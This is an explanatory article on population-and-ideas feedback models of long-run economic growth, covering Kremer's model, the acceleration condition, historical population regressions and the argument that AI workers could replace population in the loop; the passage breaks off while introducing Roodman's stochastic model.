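# Population and ideas feedback models of growth, and AI as a substitute for population

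## What is the argument, and what must one know to follow it?

Population and ideas feedback models are economic models that trace the long acceleration of economic growth to the number of people alive. In these models, people come up with ideas, ideas let an economy produce more, and higher output supports more people, who come up with more ideas. This cycle is usually called the ideas feedback loop. A further argument is that falling birth rates broke the loop in the nineteenth century, and that AI systems able to do people's work could restore it, in which case growth might start to speed up again.

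### The record that needs explaining

For most of the past, the human population hardly grew. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) assembled estimates of world population going back a million years. Four of these estimates show the broad pattern. The doubling times in the last column are calculated from the growth rates.

| Period | World population at the start | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
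|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | about 15,000 years |
| AD 1 to 200 | 170 million | 0.06% | about 1,200 years |
| 1500 to 1600 | 425 million | 0.25% | about 280 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 3 billion | 2.0% | about 34 years |

The growth rate did not rise as smoothly as it appears to in the four rows. In the same estimates, population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, faster than in the two centuries after AD 1, and it shrank in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck. The early figures are also very rough, but the rise from a few thousandths of a percent to 2 percent is far too large to be the result of such errors.

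Average world output per person, by contrast, did not even double between 5000 BC and 1800. In *The Reality of Economic Growth*, the economist Brad DeLong estimates that it rose from $130 a year to $250 over that period, then reached $850 by 1900 and $2,030 by 1950. In the United States, which is often used to represent the richest countries, income per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, according to Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. *The Facts of Economic Growth* reports that this pace took it from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014.

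A theory of long-run growth has to explain why growth sped up enormously over thousands of years and then held at a steady rate in the richest countries.

### The argument in three steps

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, set out the whole argument in a 2021 summary of a report by its researcher Tom Davidson, roughly as follows.

The first step in the argument is that more people produce more ideas, and for most of history more ideas led to more people. Growth therefore sped up as the population rose.

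The second step in the argument is that, from about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children even as they grew wealthier. New ideas kept raising incomes but no longer increased the population. This broke the feedback loop between population and ideas, and growth stopped speeding up.

Step 3 is that AI workers could take the place of people in the loop. An AI worker is a running AI system, with a robot if the job needs one, that does the work of one person. Wealth buys more computers, better designs let each computer run more AI workers, and the additional workers find more ideas, so growth speeds up again.

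Suppose, as Open Philanthropy does, that every 100 new ideas let the population double, and that a small early population needs 3,000 years to find the first 100. If each person stays as inventive as before, a population twice the size finds the next 100 in 1,500 years, and one twice as large again needs only 750. Growth speeds up because more people find ideas faster, and those ideas let the population grow further. "Ideas" here includes more than science, such as a new way of planting or a custom that makes people fall ill less often.

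The last step of the argument concerns a possible large increase in economic growth. Gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year, has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. Open Philanthropy uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30 percent a year, at which the world economy would double every two to three years.

One can accept each step of the argument without accepting the next. Someone may think that the loop drove growth before 1880 but that growth levelled off for another reason, such as ideas becoming harder to find. Someone else may agree that falling birth rates broke the loop but doubt that AI workers could restore it. AI workers would have to start companies, do frontier research and improve factories, and any essential task that only people can do would limit the gains from the rest.

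The last step does not wholly depend on the history either. Open Philanthropy argues that standard growth models, which economists designed to explain growth since 1900, often imply explosive growth if AI can replace human workers. Evidence that the loop had little to do with the Industrial Revolution would therefore not refute the case for an AI-driven acceleration, but it would weaken it. Most papers on long-run growth favor explanations based on a one-off change in the structure of the economy around the Industrial Revolution, and Open Philanthropy concedes that these explanations give less reason to expect faster growth from AI.

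### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. Anything that grows by 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years, whether it starts at a hundred or a billion. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the size of the thing that is growing. For example, two villages might each start with 100 people. The first always grows by 1 percent a year, while the second grows by 1 percent a year when it has 100 people, 2 percent when it has 200, 4 percent when it has 400, and so on.

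| Year | Village with exponential growth | Village with hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 165 | 200 |
| 75 | 212 | 400 |
| 90 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 269 | 10,000 |

The two villages look fairly similar for half a century, but then the second grows much faster. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the next 12.5, and the formula reaches infinity in year 100. No real population does that, so a hyperbolic formula may fit a long stretch of history but must fail before the year it reaches infinity. The interesting question is what makes it fail. Kremer notes that the formula in his own model would give an infinite population in finite time were it not for the fall in birth rates.

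American incomes grow exponentially, at a steady 2 percent a year. World population did not grow exponentially from 10,000 BC to the 1960s, since its growth rate rose several hundredfold. But a rising growth rate is not enough to show that growth was hyperbolic, because a single shift from slow to fast exponential growth would also raise the rate. Most of the dispute over the historical record is about which of these two patterns it contains.

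### Land, people and technology

Economists use a production function to describe how an economy turns inputs into output. In the notation that will serve throughout, the one in Kremer's model is

Y = A · L^(1−γ) · T^γ

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of people and T is land. Land is a fixed input: nobody can make more of it. That lets one set T equal to 1 and drop it, which leaves income per person as

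y = Y / L = A · L^(−γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) is the fixed-input share, the share of output due to the input that cannot increase. Kremer regards one-third as a generous estimate for a farming economy. Landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop, and even very poor economies do some work that needs little land, such as building and making clothes.

With γ at one-third, twice as many people on the same land produce about 1.59 times as much, so income per person falls by about 21 percent. Technology would have to improve by about 26 percent to make up the loss. If γ were zero, income per person would depend on technology alone.

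Tools and buildings do not appear in the formula. They are accumulable inputs, meaning an economy can add to them by spending output, and Kremer finds that including them does not substantially change the analysis.

What decides the number of people? The Malthusian assumption, after Thomas Malthus's essay of 1798, is that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Call that level ȳ. It need not be the edge of starvation, since it also depends on how many children people want at a given income. Now let technology improve by 10 percent. Income rises by 10 percent, the population grows, the land becomes more crowded, and income falls until it is back at ȳ. With γ at one-third the process ends when there are 33 percent more people, each exactly as well off as before. In symbols, the population settles at

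L = (A / ȳ)^(1/γ)

Under this assumption, better technology increases the population but not income per person. The assumption would explain why incomes barely moved between 5000 BC and 1800. It also lets economists infer changes in early technology, which left few direct records, from population size.

### The demographic transition

The Malthusian assumption does not describe rich countries today, where incomes are many times higher than in 1800 and families are smaller. Demographers call the change from high to low death and birth rates the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food supplies and sanitation improve, and population grows very quickly until birth rates fall too. In northern Europe, birth rates began to decline in the late nineteenth century. The world population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent a year.

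If technology improves by the same 10 percent but the population does not grow in response, everyone becomes 10 percent richer, and there are no additional people to think of the next improvement. Growth can continue, because people still have ideas and a population that is growing for other reasons has more of them.

Before the demographic transition, people came close to being an accumulable input, because an economy that produced more food soon had more workers. After the transition, producing more no longer led to more workers. AI workers would be fully accumulable, since anyone with enough money could pay for more computers to run them on. Unlike a tractor, which only makes a farmer more productive, they could also come up with new ideas. This is why, in this argument, AI workers are a possible replacement for population growth.

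### Why the number of people matters for ideas

In the production function, with A held constant, each extra person makes everyone else poorer. The advantage of a larger population comes from ideas, which are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Kenneth Arrow in 1962 and Paul Romer in 1990 pointed out that the cost of inventing a technology therefore does not depend on how many people go on to use it.

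Jones illustrates the point with office work. A country needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them. Similarly, a factory owner can double production by building an identical factory on identical land, with the same number of machines and workers, and reusing the blueprint. Doubling all the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and any improvement in the blueprint raises it further. Income per person thus depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, so twice as many inventors can raise everyone's income even if no inventor does better than before.

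The feedback between population and ideas doesn't imply that the most populous countries should be the richest, because ideas cross borders. Kremer observes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, and attributes this to its schooling and institutions, which let it use technology invented elsewhere. The population that matters for the feedback loop is everyone whose ideas can reach a place, however slowly, which for most modern countries is close to the whole world.

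A larger population has two opposing effects on income per person. Limited natural resources must be shared among more people, which lowers income, but innovation is faster, which raises it. Eden and Kuruc (2024) describe these as competing forces in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. Malthus was concerned with the first, but the feedback models need both.

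### Early versions of the loop

The idea that more people means more inventors is old. In *Population and Economic Growth*, Simon Kuznets (1967) argued that a larger population has more creators of new knowledge as well as more producers of goods, and asked why larger populations should not achieve what smaller ones had achieved before. He did not claim this as a general law, and he thought rapid population growth might well hold back the poor countries of his day.

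In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource*, Julian Simon argued that the most important economic effect of population growth is the knowledge that additional people contribute, and that in the long run this effect is large enough to outweigh all the costs. He was thinking of ordinary workers, such as a supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat, as much as scientists. He traced the idea to William Petty, who in 1682 thought an ingenious man was more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400.

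Ester Boserup (1965), in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, connected population and technology differently, arguing that crowding drives farmers to change their methods. *Provisioning an Early City*, a study of farming around Angkor in Cambodia, summarizes the responses she described, in which farmers facing scarcer land work longer hours, enrich the soil, leave fields fallow for less time and take up better tools. Boserup cared about the number of people per field, whereas Kuznets and Simon cared about the total number of minds. A vast, thinly settled region could have many people in total but very few per field. Kremer objects that if need drove invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent, whereas over most of history income and the pace of technological change rose together.

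Malthus argued that technology determines population size, and Boserup argued that population size affects technology. According to *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being*, Ronald Lee was the first to combine the two ideas in a dynamic model. Kremer's 1993 model closely follows Lee's but replaces Boserup's mechanism, in which population pressure pushes farmers to change their methods, with the idea from Kuznets and Simon that a larger population has more inventors.

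## How does the loop between people and ideas make growth speed up?

In Kremer's simplest model, people use technology to produce output, output limits the number of people, and people improve technology. Together, these relationships imply that a large population grows at a higher percentage rate than a small one. In a fuller version of the model, the same loop could eventually raise incomes and lower birth rates.

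### Three equations become one

The first equation is the production function, with land equal to 1:

Y = A · L^(1−γ)

The second gives the population at which income per person is back at ȳ, as the Malthusian assumption requires. Kremer begins by assuming that population gets there at once whenever technology improves:

L = (A / ȳ)^(1/γ)

The third equation describes invention. Kremer assumes that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. He also assumes that better technology helps people invent exactly as much as it helps them farm. If technology is twice as good, the same number of people add twice as much to it in a year. The growth rate of technology is then

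(dA/dt) / A = δ · L

where δ stands for the inventiveness of each person.

Since ȳ and γ are constants, the second equation makes population grow 1/γ times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if γ is one-third. Substituting the third equation gives the growth rate of population:

(dL/dt) / L = (δ / γ) · L

Everything on the right except L is constant, so the growth rate of population is proportional to population.

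Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, explain the result with an example in which the world's population grows from 10 million to 100 million. The world then has ten times as many potential inventors, so technology and the number of people it can feed both grow at ten times the percentage rate. Since the population is also ten times larger, it gains 100 times as many people each year.

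In Kremer's model, a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. In the usual models of animal populations, the growth rate is constant when food is unlimited and falls as numbers rise when food is short. Kremer's model also differs from exponential growth because the total number of people sharing ideas affects the growth rate. If two unconnected countries both grow by 1 percent a year, their combined population also grows by 1 percent. But if a world of a billion people in Kremer's model split into two equal halves that never exchanged ideas, each half would grow at half the rate.

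In 1960, before Kremer's explanation, the electrical engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted almost the same formula to world population. They jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. To justify the equation, they argued that people who communicate can form a coalition against nature. Kremer's model has a more specific mechanism, in which inventors' ideas raise the number of people the land can feed.

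### A worked example

Kremer estimated from his population series that each additional billion people is associated with a 0.524 percentage point rise in the annual population growth rate, so a world of one billion would grow by 0.524 percent a year and a world of two billion by 1.048 percent. If γ is one-third, technology improves a third as fast as population grows, so a world of one billion would improve its technology by about 0.17 percent a year.

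With L in billions, the equation is dL/dt = 0.00524 · L². It has a simple solution, because 1/L falls by the same amount, 0.00524, every year:

1/L(t) = 1/L(0) − 0.00524 · t

If the population L starts at one billion, 1/L is 1, with L measured in billions. It falls to one-half, or two billion people, after about 95 years, to one-quarter after another 48 years, and to one-eighth after another 24. After 191 years it reaches zero, which would mean an infinite population.

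Starting from the 0.9 billion people in Kremer's series for 1800, the formula gives an infinite population 212 years later, in about 2012. Its values stay close to the recorded population for a century and then rise far above it.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Population in Kremer's series (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1850 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 1900 | 1.70 | 1.63 |
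| 1950 | 3.08 | 2.52 |
| 1990 | 8.66 | 5.33 |

Part of the gap comes from compounding errors, because once the formula's population estimate is a little too high, its growth rate is too high as well. But by 1980 the formula overestimated growth even when applied to the actual population of 4.45 billion, giving 2.3 percent a year when the true rate was 1.8 percent.

### When does growth speed up?

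The simple model fixes two things that could easily be otherwise: how much research increases with population, and how much existing technology helps. The more general research equation, which Kremer took from Charles Jones, leaves both open:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as much research. λ would be below 1 if people often came up with the same ideas, and above 1 if they made one another more inventive. Kuznets believed it was above 1, because so much innovation happens in cities, where people meet and specialize.

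The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the amount each person adds to it. In the simple model, φ equals 1. If φ is zero, each person adds the same absolute amount at every level of technology. If φ is negative, each person adds less as technology advances, as one would expect if people find the easiest ideas first.

Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). Under the Malthusian assumption A equals ȳ · L^γ, so one can replace A and write everything in terms of population:

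(dL/dt) / L = (δ / γ) · ȳ^(φ−1) · L^(λ − γ(1−φ))

Growth speeds up if the final exponent on L, B = λ − γ(1 − φ), is positive. This is the acceleration condition.

The two parts of B have opposite effects on growth when φ is below 1. Doubling the population multiplies research by 2^λ, which speeds growth up. But the world can only feed twice as many people if technology is already 2^γ times as high, and a higher level of technology is harder to raise by a given percentage. For example, if λ is 1, φ is 0 and γ is one-third, twice as many people do twice as much research on a technology that is 1.26 times as high, so the growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.59. In the simple model, it doubles.

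Suppose that the first doubling of population takes 100 years. The doublings after it depend on B as follows.

| B | First four doublings (years) | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | The formula reaches infinity after 200 years |
| 0.5 | 100, 71, 50, 35 | The formula reaches infinity after about 341 years |
| 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | Growth is exponential |
| −0.5 | 100, 141, 200, 283 | Growth slows down forever without stopping |

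Groth (2014), in *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, explains that when B is zero or negative, population can always grow fast enough to keep pace with technology, so income stays near ȳ indefinitely. The economy must eventually leave the Malthusian state only when B is positive.

The acceleration condition is lenient. With λ at 1 and γ at one-third, it fails only if φ is −2 or lower. At −2, every doubling of technology would cut what each person adds to it to a quarter, so growth can speed up even as ideas become much harder to find. This is because land accounts for only a modest share of output, so a small improvement in technology feeds many more people, all of whom can look for ideas. If γ were 0.1, which Kremer uses as an example for an economy where capital also matters, φ would have to fall to −9 for the condition to fail. The condition is this lenient only because population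 grows whenever output does.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, solves the model for any value of B and finds that every positive B makes it reach infinity at a finite date. The time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At the 0.47 percent a year that the worked example gives for 1800, that is 212 years if B is 1 and 424 years if B is one-half. Commenting on the forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that debating whether B equals 1 missed the question in the title, which depends on whether B is above zero. He is right about the mathematics, but the exact value still matters for estimating the date.

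### Where Kremer's values for λ and φ come from

Over most of history, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population, so B was about 1. This does not determine λ and φ, because many pairs of values give the same B. For example, if γ is one-third, then λ = 0 and φ = 4 also give a B of 1, but people would have no effect on technology, so there would be no loop. Technology would improve faster the more of it there was, and population would grow as a result.

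Kremer rejects this version because it predicts a larger speed-up in growth than later occurred. With φ at 4, a doubling of technology, such as happened after the Second World War, would have made technology grow eight times as fast. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century, and by no more than another 1.5 points over the twentieth. Kremer concludes that φ cannot be above 1. He admits that φ might have been about 4 until recently and then dropped, but finds this less plausible than the explanation that research needs people. If φ is at most 1 and B is about 1, then λ must be at least about 1.

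To get exact numbers, Kremer adds a second condition, which Robert Lucas suggested to him. In a modern economy population no longer follows output, so suppose it grows at some steady rate n. Technology can then grow at a constant rate only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^(1−φ), which gives

growth rate of technology = λ · n / (1 − φ)

Kremer assumes that technology grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, so λ must be twice 1 − φ. With γ at one-third, the historical condition is λ − (1 − φ)/3 = 1. Solving the two equations gives 1 − φ = 3/5, so φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5.

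These values are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If n were 2 percent instead of 1, the same two conditions would give φ = −1/2 and λ = 3/2, and existing technology would hinder research instead of helping it. The calculation also assumes that λ, φ and γ were the same for hunter-gatherers as for the modern economies that do most of the inventing. It shows that one research equation can fit both ancient acceleration and steady modern growth, but it doesn't reliably measure either exponent.

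### Why income creeps up and births then fall

The simple model cannot hold forever, because people can have only so many children. Long before the date when the formula makes population infinite, it requires population to grow faster than is humanly possible. Kremer's fuller model therefore makes population growth depend on income. Very poor populations shrink because many people die. At an income of ȳ, population is stable. Above ȳ, it grows, and it grows faster as income rises, up to an income Kremer calls y*. Beyond y*, richer people have fewer children and population growth falls.

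In this version, income has to rise gradually. With γ at one-third, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income constant. As population rises, technology improves faster, so population must grow faster too, and it does so only if people are better off. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1 percent of income above ȳ adds 0.05 percentage points to population growth. Income must then be only 1.2 percent above ȳ for population to grow at 0.06 percent a year, as it did in the first two centuries AD, 5 percent above for the 0.25 percent of the sixteenth century, and 40 percent above for the 2 percent of the 1960s.

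Eventually, technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up at any income. If population can grow by at most 2 percent a year, it falls behind permanently once technology improves by more than about 0.67 percent a year. Income then rises faster, and births decline once it passes y*.

Kremer could not solve the two equations of the fuller model exactly, so he drew a diagram with population on one axis and income on the other, and worked out which way an economy would move from each point. A small population with a high income grows quickly and becomes poorer. A population too poor to replace itself shrinks, and the survivors become richer. Either way, the economy ends up in a region where population and income both rise, and stays there. In this model, an economy therefore needs no outside event to escape a nearly constant income, provided that φ is not above 1 and the acceleration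 condition holds.

After births have fallen, and if φ is below 1, income per person grows in the long run at

(λ / (1 − φ) − γ) · n

With Kremer's values and population growth of 1 percent a year, income per person grows about 1.7 percent a year. Technology grows 2 percent, but more people share the same land, which offsets part of the gain. If the population instead keeps shrinking at high incomes, it falls towards zero in the model, whatever the value of φ. If φ is exactly 1 and the population levels off, technology keeps growing at a constant rate.

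Technology also cannot become infinite on any particular date if population can grow by no more than 2 percent a year, because the number of inventors then increases at most exponentially. This holds as long as φ is 1 or less. Slow human reproduction is enough to prevent the explosion even before people decide to have fewer children.

### Two neighboring models

In Ronald Lee's 1988 model, from which Kremer started, growth speeds up but does not become infinite at any finite date. This is because the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of population and technology rather than on their levels. A logarithm rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, so going from 10 million people to 100 million adds as much to the growth rate of technology as going from 100 million to a billion. In Kremer's simple model, each of these steps multiplies that growth rate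 by ten.

In a simplified version of Lee's model, population is the only variable and its growth rate is proportional to its logarithm. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three might take 58, 42 and 32 years, compared with 50, 25 and 12.5 in Kremer's model. Kremer's intervals never add up to more than 200 years, however many there are, so population becomes infinite within that time. The total of Lee's intervals grows without limit, so population becomes enormous but is finite in every year. The logarithm of population grows exponentially in Lee's model, which is called double-exponential growth.

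A date at which growth becomes infinite returns in Kremer's model, which Roodman attributes to Kremer's use of standard production functions. What we know about prehistoric inventors doesn't settle which formula is right. Growth speeds up in both models and the first few doublings look much alike, so the infinite date depends a good deal on the choice of formula.

Lee's model also suggests why the loop might be hard to detect. If population rises for some outside reason, people are poorer at first, perhaps for several centuries, because the land is more crowded and the extra ideas take time to accumulate. Income later rises above where it would have been. Even population swings that last 500 years push income the opposite way, so an observer could easily conclude that more people only make everyone poorer.

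Kremer assumed that population growth rises and later falls as incomes grow. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) derives this pattern from parents' choices about how many children to have. People in the model need a minimum amount of consumption and also want children, who take time to raise. When people are close to the minimum, a higher wage lets them afford more children, and fewer people die. When they are comfortable, a higher wage mainly increases the income they give up by spending time on children, so they have fewer.

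Jones also added property rights. Kremer keeps the share of effort that goes into research constant, so only the number of people can change the amount of research. In Jones's model, that share depends on how much of the economy's output goes to inventors, which represents patents and other institutions that make inventing worthwhile. If the share of people looking for ideas rose from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, there would be ten times as many inventors even if the population hadn't grown. With λ at 1, this would increase the production of new technology as much as a tenfold rise in population would.

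According to Roodman, Jones fitted his model to population and income from 25,000 BC onwards, with φ at one-half. The model still contains the feedback loop, but some of the acceleration can come from better institutions, which Kremer's model does not allow. The contribution from institutions is limited because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent, whereas the equations put no ceiling on population.

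### What the result depends on

Kremer's simple model treats the whole world as a single pool of inventors, even for periods when people in Tasmania did not know China existed. Kremer argues that the model works however long ideas take to spread. Over the million years he studies, people had time to pass on the use of fire, iron tools and the domestication of the dog.

Korotayev and Malkov thought that neither Kremer nor others who had built such models had answered this objection properly. Their answer is that most people lived in a connected region. Farm animals, cereals, the plough, the wheel and bronze spread across North Africa and Eurasia over a few thousand years, and by the first millennium BC ironworking could spread across the whole region within a few centuries. Tasmania had about 4,000 people, so its isolation made no difference to the world total.

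This works well for the distant past, when population took thousands of years to double and a delay of a few centuries hardly mattered. It works less well for the eighteenth century, when population was doubling in less than two hundred years and an idea that took a century to arrive came from a much smaller population than the one that received it. Kremer left slow diffusion to future research.

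Crowding might also make people less inventive. Kremer noticed that some poor and populous countries, such as India and China, did little research for their size, and he allowed inventiveness to depend on income. Suppose γ is one-third and each person's chance of inventing something is proportional to the square of income. Doubling the population on the same land then cuts income by 21 percent and each person's inventiveness by 37 percent, but total invention still rises by 26 percent because there are twice as many people. More people would mean less invention only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. In an economy that also uses capital, where land's share is 0.1, it would have to rise faster than the seventh power.

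In Kremer's model, though, population grows because technology has improved, so people are no poorer than before and have no reason to be less inventive. Comparing crowded and sparsely populated countries at one moment is therefore a poor guide to what happens over thousands of years.

People might also have become more inventive. Human brains have grown by about half over the million years that Kremer covers. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) describes a model in which larger populations produce more mutations, some of which make people more inventive. In that model, evolution adds to the acceleration at first, but population growth gradually becomes the main cause.

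The assumption that nobody forgets a technology is harder to defend. Kremer knew of societies that had lost skills, and he pointed out that if technology is gradually lost, a small enough population may stagnate or even die out. He thought this mattered only in particular cases, not for the world as a whole, but his own estimate suggests it could have mattered more widely. If a billion people improve technology by 0.17 percent a year, the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC would have improved it by only about 0.0007 percent a year. Losing 1 percent of technology every thousand years would have more than cancelled that improvement.

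Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all decay unless people renew them. He ran it twice, with population starting at 1 both times and the other three inputs starting at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. With the higher value, the economy grew slowly for a very long time and then exploded around 1800, because he had chosen that value to produce that date. With the lower value, the economy shrank. If technology can decay, acceleration isn't certain, and early luck may decide whether a society's growth ever speeds up.

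Disasters matter in a similar way, depending on what they destroy. A plague kills people but leaves most of their knowledge intact. Each survivor has more land, so the population recovers. A change in climate that makes farming less productive acts like a loss of technology. Collins observes that growth then falls back to the rate it had when the population was last that small, and that repeated shocks could keep a population small forever.

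The remaining assumption is that income stays near a constant, which lets economists infer technology from population alone. Kremer argues that population adjusts quickly compared with the slow progress of early technology, and that income could not have changed nearly as much as population, which grew about thirty-fivefold between 10,000 and 200 BC. Collins also considers immediate population adjustment a mild assumption over such long periods.

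Income was not perfectly constant, however. DeLong estimates that it nearly doubled between 5000 BC and 1800, while in Kremer's series population grew from 5 million to 900 million. If γ is one-third, population growth alone implies that technology improved by a factor of 5.6, and including the rise in income brings this to almost 11. Population alone therefore gives a rather low estimate of technological progress up to 1800.

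## Do the records of population and output show the speeding up?

If the ideas feedback loop operated for thousands of years, growth should have quickened as population rose, long before the Industrial Revolution. Nobody counted the world's population before modern times, so any test of this depends on reconstructions. Some researchers see one long acceleration in them, while others see a few eras of roughly steady growth, with a jump in the growth rate from each era to the next.

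### A formula with a date

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, the engineers who dated infinite population to 13 November 2026, worked from 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve that came closest to the estimates was

L(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. With 100 years left, in late 1926, the formula gives 1.9 billion people and a growth rate of about 1 percent a year. This is the pattern of Kremer's simple model, in which B is 1.

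The formula typically differed from the estimates by 7 percent, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The three engineers also calculated that, with the formula and the population figures up to their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

World population stayed above the formula's predictions for more than three decades. Umpleby titled a 1987 paper *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994. But in the 1980s population grew by only 1.8 percent a year, when the formula required about 2.4 percent. The formula then increasingly overestimated the population, giving 6.9 billion people for 2000 and 27 billion for 2020. On November 13, 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people, and the population was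 growing by less than 1 percent a year.

Fits of the same kind give different dates. Taagepera (2013), in *A world population growth model*, reports that population over the 1,500 years up to 1900 fits a near-hyperbola that reaches infinity around 2000. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that fits to population and to economic output both reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years.

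The failed forecast doesn't refute the feedback loop, because Kremer's fuller model also has birth rates falling once people are rich enough. But it shows that a formula can fit past data well and still forecast badly. This one matched nearly 2,000 years of estimates to within 7 percent, and about 60 years later it was wrong by a factor of more than three.

### Kremer's regressions

Kremer ran the best-known test, on his million-year population series. His figures before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Those from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and most later ones from the United Nations. McEvedy and Jones added up regional estimates. The estimates from 200 BC onwards rest largely on written records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Earlier estimates rest on archaeology and anthropology.

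The series has 37 periods, the longest 700,000 years and the shortest ten. For each period, Kremer compared the average population growth rate with the population at the start. If the pace of technological progress did not depend on the number of people, the two should be unrelated. In his simple model, the growth rate is proportional to population, so a straight line fitted to the points should pass through zero.

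It nearly does. The line's slope is the 0.524 percentage points per billion people used in the worked example, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate) of 0.026. The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, though much of that close fit comes from the last two centuries, when population and growth were both far higher than before. The table compares the growth rates implied by the line with those in Kremer's series.

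| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Growth implied by the line (% a year) | Growth in the series (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 to 4000 BC | 5 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 1000 to 500 BC | 50 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| AD 200 to 400 | 190 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1000 to 1100 | 265 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1300 to 1400 | 360 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| 1500 to 1600 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1700 to 1750 | 610 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
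| 1850 to 1875 | 1,200 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1950 to 1960 | 2,516 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 1980 to 1990 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The line's early errors are tiny in percentage points but very large relative to the growth rates it implies. Population grew about five times as fast as the line implies between 1000 and 500 BC. It did not grow at all between AD 200 and 400, when it was nearly four times as large as in 1000 BC.

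Kremer checked whether the result depended on his choices. A growth rate averaged over thousands of years contains less chance variation than one averaged over ten, so he also ran versions of the analysis that give long periods more weight.

| Version | Periods | Extra growth per billion people (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All periods | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 |
| After 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 |
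| All periods, weighted by length | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 |
| After 200 BC, weighted by length | 27 | 0.548 | 0.038 |
| Evenly spaced, 200 BC to 1990 | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 |

The last figure is about twice as high because its periods are around 200 years long. Growth speeds up within each period, so the average rate is well above the starting rate.

Other population series gave similar results: 0.522 with Deevey's, 0.497 with Colin Clark's and 0.816 with John Durand's, which has only five periods. Europe, China and India taken separately gave 1.55, 1.21 and 4.08. The regional numbers should be higher if ideas cross borders, because each region has only a fraction of the world's people but can use ideas from all of them.

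Kremer also estimated B instead of assuming it is 1. His estimate depended on the weighting and on whether he included the two decades after 1970, when birth rates were falling. It was 1.03 weighted and 1.43 unweighted with those decades, and 1.22 weighted and 0.91 unweighted without them. He advised treating these estimates with caution, since quite different values of B fit almost equally well.

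Kremer's tests for sudden changes gave mixed results. With the weighted data, he found no clear break in 200 BC or 1970. Without the weights, growth before 200 BC was higher than the later pattern implies, and a break appeared in 1970. He found no break in 1800 with the full series, but one appeared when he ended the series in 1960. Kremer thought it plausible that people became more inventive around the Industrial Revolution, or that a cluster of related inventions came at once.

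Random errors in the population figures should hide the relationship between population and growth. If a historian puts the population of some year too low, growth after it looks too fast, and a small population seems to have grown quickly. Kremer also considered whether a theory had shaped McEvedy and Jones's guesses. As far as he could tell, they believed that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which would bias their guesses against his model.

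### A model with chance built in

Kremer's method treats each period's error as a separate accident. In a feedback model it can't be, because a plague that kills millions also removes the inventors who would have sped up later growth. Roodman considers Kremer's statistics inconsistent for this reason, and in 2020 he built a model in which every shock carries forward. In rough form, it is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

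where Y is gross world product, s reflects how much output people reinvest, and δ is a constant rate of loss or gain. A new shock arrives at every instant, so the equation produces a whole range of possible histories. Roodman looked for the values that make the actual history most probable.

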